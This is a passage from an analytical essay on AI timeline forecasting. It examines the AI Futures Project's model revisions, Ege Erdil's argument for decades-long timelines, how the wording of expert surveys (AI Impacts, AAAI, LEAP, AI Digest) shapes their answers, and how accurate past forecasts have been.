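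The delay in December came mostly from correcting the model. With Lifland's settings, the forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. AI Futures attributes about two of the five years to a lower estimate of how much AI helps with research, since the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added another. Only about seven months came from new data, which showed 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The outside critic titotal had already objected to the original model at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and thought most of those objections survived an update in June 2025.

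New data mattered much more in April. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, after METR published its version 1.1 estimates and tested new models. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That last change was a judgement, and another forecaster could have seen the same model and kept the requirement at three years.

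In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their scenario and estimated that progress was at about 65% of its pace, which they later raised to 75%. Coding uplift was much further behind than most other measures, partly because they had overestimated it at the start. AI Futures Project explains that they made that estimate before METR's first programmer study, which found that AI tools slowed developers down.

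The November revision was the most abrupt. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) based it mainly on METR's investigation of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.

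To get new dates, the forecasters kept only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those simulations was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Selecting simulations this way is questionable, because the speed-up meant that something in the model was probably wrong, and the forecasters couldn't establish what. They therefore have good reason to expect faster progress, but less reason to trust any exact date from the model.

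The figure of 1.7 is also uncertain. METR's central estimate, an acceleration of 1.9, comes from Anthropic's internal capability score, whose yearly gain grew from about 15 points to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Counting only the 80% of the extra speed that METR tentatively credited to AI gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.24 at the low end of METR's range, an acceleration of 1.3. The revision is based on evidence, but from only one investigation, whose central estimate could be far off.

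A median forecast also doesn't show how likely each forecaster thinks it is that something is missing. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an Automated Coder were only about two years apart, but Kokotajlo was 90% confident of one by April 2030 and Lifland by October 2070. Lifland had moved the model's forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Halstead likewise cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Forecasters account for a possible missing breakthrough mostly through these adjustments, which they make by intuition after running the model.

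### Erdil's case for several more decades

Ege Erdil thinks the list of missing abilities is much longer than these forecasts imply. In April 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected AI to be able to replace remote workers in about 2045. He and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that a decade of enormous growth in computing power had produced only a few major abilities: playing difficult games, using language well, and reasoning about subjects like mathematics. Working coherently for long periods, acting independently, and fully understanding images and video might each need a similar effort.

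By their rough count, one major ability had appeared for every thousandfold increase in computing power. Such an increase takes about five years if computing power grows fourfold a year, but 17 years if growth falls to 50% a year, as it might after 2030 if chip production becomes the limit. If growth does slow then, a single ability missing in 2025 would still arrive around 2030, but the last of three would not arrive until the 2060s. Erdil also doubts that AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power, so he doesn't expect automated research to supply the missing abilities quickly.

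This argument gives more weight to missing abilities than any of the models above, but it depends on how you count them. "Reasoning" could be one ability or a dozen, and nobody knows how many are left. Progress over the last 18 months is also evidence against the idea that each ability needs a thousandfold increase in computing power for training. Models got much better at long tasks, unfamiliar games and controlling robots, while that computing power grew by far less.

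Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over those 18 months and found that most AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public had expected slower progress. His own March 2025 projections, which extended existing trends to the end of 2026, were also too slow.

Erdil could answer that these gains were mostly on tasks with clear results, and that they haven't yet produced a system that can do a whole job. That is a fair reply about remote work in general, which the 2045 date refers to, but it is much weaker against an early date for an Automated Coder, which needs fewer of the missing abilities. An Automated Coder could arrive in 2028 and fully automated remote work in 2045, provided that AI that codes well can't quickly discover the other missing abilities.

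## What expert surveys ask and what they find

Someone has to choose the inputs to the models behind these forecasts. Surveys avoid that step by asking many people directly when they expect human-level AI. But small changes to a question can shift the answers by decades, and few surveys ask which abilities are missing or how large an advance each one needs.

### Two dates 69 years apart

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed a survey to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research. About 18,500 emails arrived, and 2,778 people (15%) answered. AI Impacts offered respondents $50, partly so that the sample wouldn't consist only of people with strong opinions about the future.

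Most respondents were randomly assigned to forecast either HLMI, which is about tasks (1,714 people), or FAOL, which is about occupations (774 people). Half of each group estimated the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves for each question. The averaged curves give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

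This gap shouldn't exist, because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the two groups presumably held similar views. The likely cause is the questions themselves or whatever came just before them. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

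Nor does the gap come from fitting curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median raw answers:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they point out some differences between the questions. Before the FAOL question, people forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would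 continue without major disruption.

Respondents may also read "task" as something short, like writing a report, but associate "occupation" with years of learning on the job. If so, the later date for occupations partly reflects doubts about abilities such as continual learning, even though the HLMI definition, read literally, includes them.

The estimates also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

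Adamczewski combines the HLMI and FAOL answers and takes the median, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This at least avoids picking whichever date suits an argument, and Adamczewski finds that the HLMI date has had far more publicity than the FAOL date. But few respondents may hold the combined view, since many were nearly certain that FAOL would happen by 2080 or 2100 and many others were nearly certain that it wouldn't.

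Expert opinion can also change quickly. The forecast date for HLMI moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, and then 13 years between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and promised the results soon in its *FAQ*, but they don't seem to have come out, so the latest published answers are older than the first reasoning models.

### What researchers expected after human level

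Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how soon after HLMI machines would be vastly better than people at all professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within 30 years. "Vastly better" included being vastly cheaper, so this is an easier target than superintelligence.

The two-year figure is surprisingly low, because HLMI already includes doing AI research better and more cheaply than people. Another group of 299 respondents judged the argument that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of these, 29% thought it likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it unlikely, and the rest gave it about an even chance. Many researchers in 2023 therefore accepted that machines might match people at everything but doubted that the long-run advances would quickly follow. The survey had no question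 about which of those advances they thought would be slow.

### What the 76% doubted

The AAAI's March 2025 survey asked about methods instead of dates. It had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research; about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). According to the AAAI's summary, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

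The phrase "current AI approaches" is ambiguous. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* took it to mean adding computing power and data to existing models. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, applied it to language models, although it could also include every other approach in use.

More importantly, the question didn't mention incremental improvements such as cleaner data, longer context windows and better harnesses. Someone who thinks scaling would be enough with a few years of ordinary engineering might therefore have answered "unlikely". So might someone who thinks AI needs one breakthrough in continual learning, or someone who thinks researchers will have to replace neural networks altogether. These people would make very different forecasts, but all three would be counted in the 76%. The question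 also had no date, so the answers don't show whether respondents expect AGI soon.

The 76% may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning, 31% chose AI with a physical body, and 36% chose the topic of AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, that would be about 150 to 260 people. Respondents also often chose topics they worked on. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 79% considered reasoning relevant to their own research.

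Their answers about reasoning suggest that many had a large change in mind. Nearly 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. Reasoning models have since improved a lot using learned weights, though they also use symbolic tools when they run programs or check formal proofs.

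The AAAI's panel of 24 researchers named more specific gaps, which The Decoder lists as long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. Models have since improved a great deal at long tasks and controlling robots, but continual learning and memory still look like gaps.

### Forecasting when a panel will agree

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks the same people for new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, many of whom don't build AI. Of the 277 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 did research at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry.

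In its eighth wave (April and May 2026), the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked how likely it was that more than half of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting competitions, also said 80% and gave a median year of 2047.

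The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate answers.

These are also forecasts of when most of the panel will agree that a system qualifies. The panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and nobody is likely to test them all. Someone who expects such a system in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it qualifies, should answer 2045. The panel could also agree too early, if an impressive system persuades most members while still failing in some occupations, but a delay seems more likely because the definition is so strict.

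A 2023 canvass of experts had a similar problem. Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports that 45% thought scientists would likely reach a consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, and 49% thought this unlikely. Those who answered "unlikely" could have meant that AGI won't exist by then or that scientists will still disagree about whether it does.

The wording of an earlier panel question had already caused a dispute. In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the closest match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated that claim.

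But a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of progress so fast that 95% of the panel will choose "rapid". Otherwise, the forecaster expects 15% to choose it. The expected share is

$$0.10 \times 95\% + 0.90 \times 15\% = 23\%$$

although this person gives only a 10% chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid. Someone else could be sure of a 23% share and see no chance of a majority. After critics including titotal explained the mistake, the institute corrected both its paper and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question in the eighth wave doesn't repeat this mistake, because it asks for the probability of a majority.

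The eighth wave also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's published highlights don't include the answers, which could show whether experts expect missing abilities to matter more than factors such as electricity or regulation.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but some shorter-term ones have already failed. When the eighth wave began, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth the experts expected by December had already happened.

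The experts' long-term forecast doesn't fit well with their short-term one. For the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, it would have to double about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030. Superforecasters predicted 2028, and members of the public 2037. The experts may have expected a slowdown, or not checked one answer against the other. If horizons have doubled every four months since Mythos Preview, as Kokotajlo assumed in April, they passed eight hours around September 2026.

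In mathematics, too, progress came sooner than most of the experts expected. In August and September 2025, the median panellist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, by 2040. If that chance is spread evenly over the period, it implies about a 5% chance by November 2026, when Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. This alone doesn't prove the forecast was bad. But Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts gave a chance of 81% and the most pessimistic quarter 30%, and a proof this early fits the optimists' forecasts better.

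Experts don't always underestimate AI progress. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and respondents forecast later dates for 15 of them in the second survey.

The best check on several forecasts at once comes from a survey that was open from late November 2024 to January 2025, which AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes. Its 421 respondents forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

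| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
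| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts were good for benchmarks but poor for revenue. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which helped some respondents by raising the starting score to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The starting revenue figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would still have led to a forecast of at most about $19 billion.

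People who expected HLMI after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts than people who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can predict benchmark scores perfectly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, if they think the benchmarks leave out the abilities that matter. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example of two people who differ mainly in how much they think benchmarks show. One year of good forecasts is therefore weak evidence about whether AI still needs a breakthrough.

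### Who answers and what they have to gain

Half of the AI Digest respondents expected HLMI by 2030. A little over a year earlier, researchers in the AI Impacts survey, which used the same definition, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Progress between the surveys explains some of the gap, but the samples were also very different. AI Digest recruited mostly through X and its own newsletter, and three-quarters of its respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. People who follow such a newsletter are probably more likely than other researchers to expect powerful AI soon.

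AI Impacts tried to limit selection bias by leaving AI risk out of its invitation, and only about 10% of its respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. However, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded less often than average and expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, so a fuller response might have given a slightly earlier date.

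Leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI much sooner than the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts or LEAP's experts do. Wladawsky-Berger's summary puts the leaders' forecasts between 2026 and 2029. An early date helps a company raise money and hire people, and a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that these incentives make the chief executives' forecasts weak evidence. That is a reason to discount the forecasts but not to ignore them, because company leaders and their staff also see unreleased models and internal results. Outsiders still can't see most of the evidence behind METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

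Academics have less money at stake, but they have professional interests. Someone who has spent twenty years on an alternative to neural networks has a reason to believe that neural networks won't be enough. They may also know the weaknesses of current systems better than a salesperson does. Readers of a survey can't tell whether an answer reflects that knowledge or that interest unless respondents were asked to explain which ability is missing and why scaling won't supply it.

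Superforecasters mostly have no such stake, and they have practice at changing their minds. LEAP measures the expected impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average superforecaster's expectation rose from 7.50 to 7.89, almost twice the rise among experts, who went from 7.86 to 8.06. But superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolve within a few years, and they can miss changes in AI even over short periods. Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much language models would help people with biological work.
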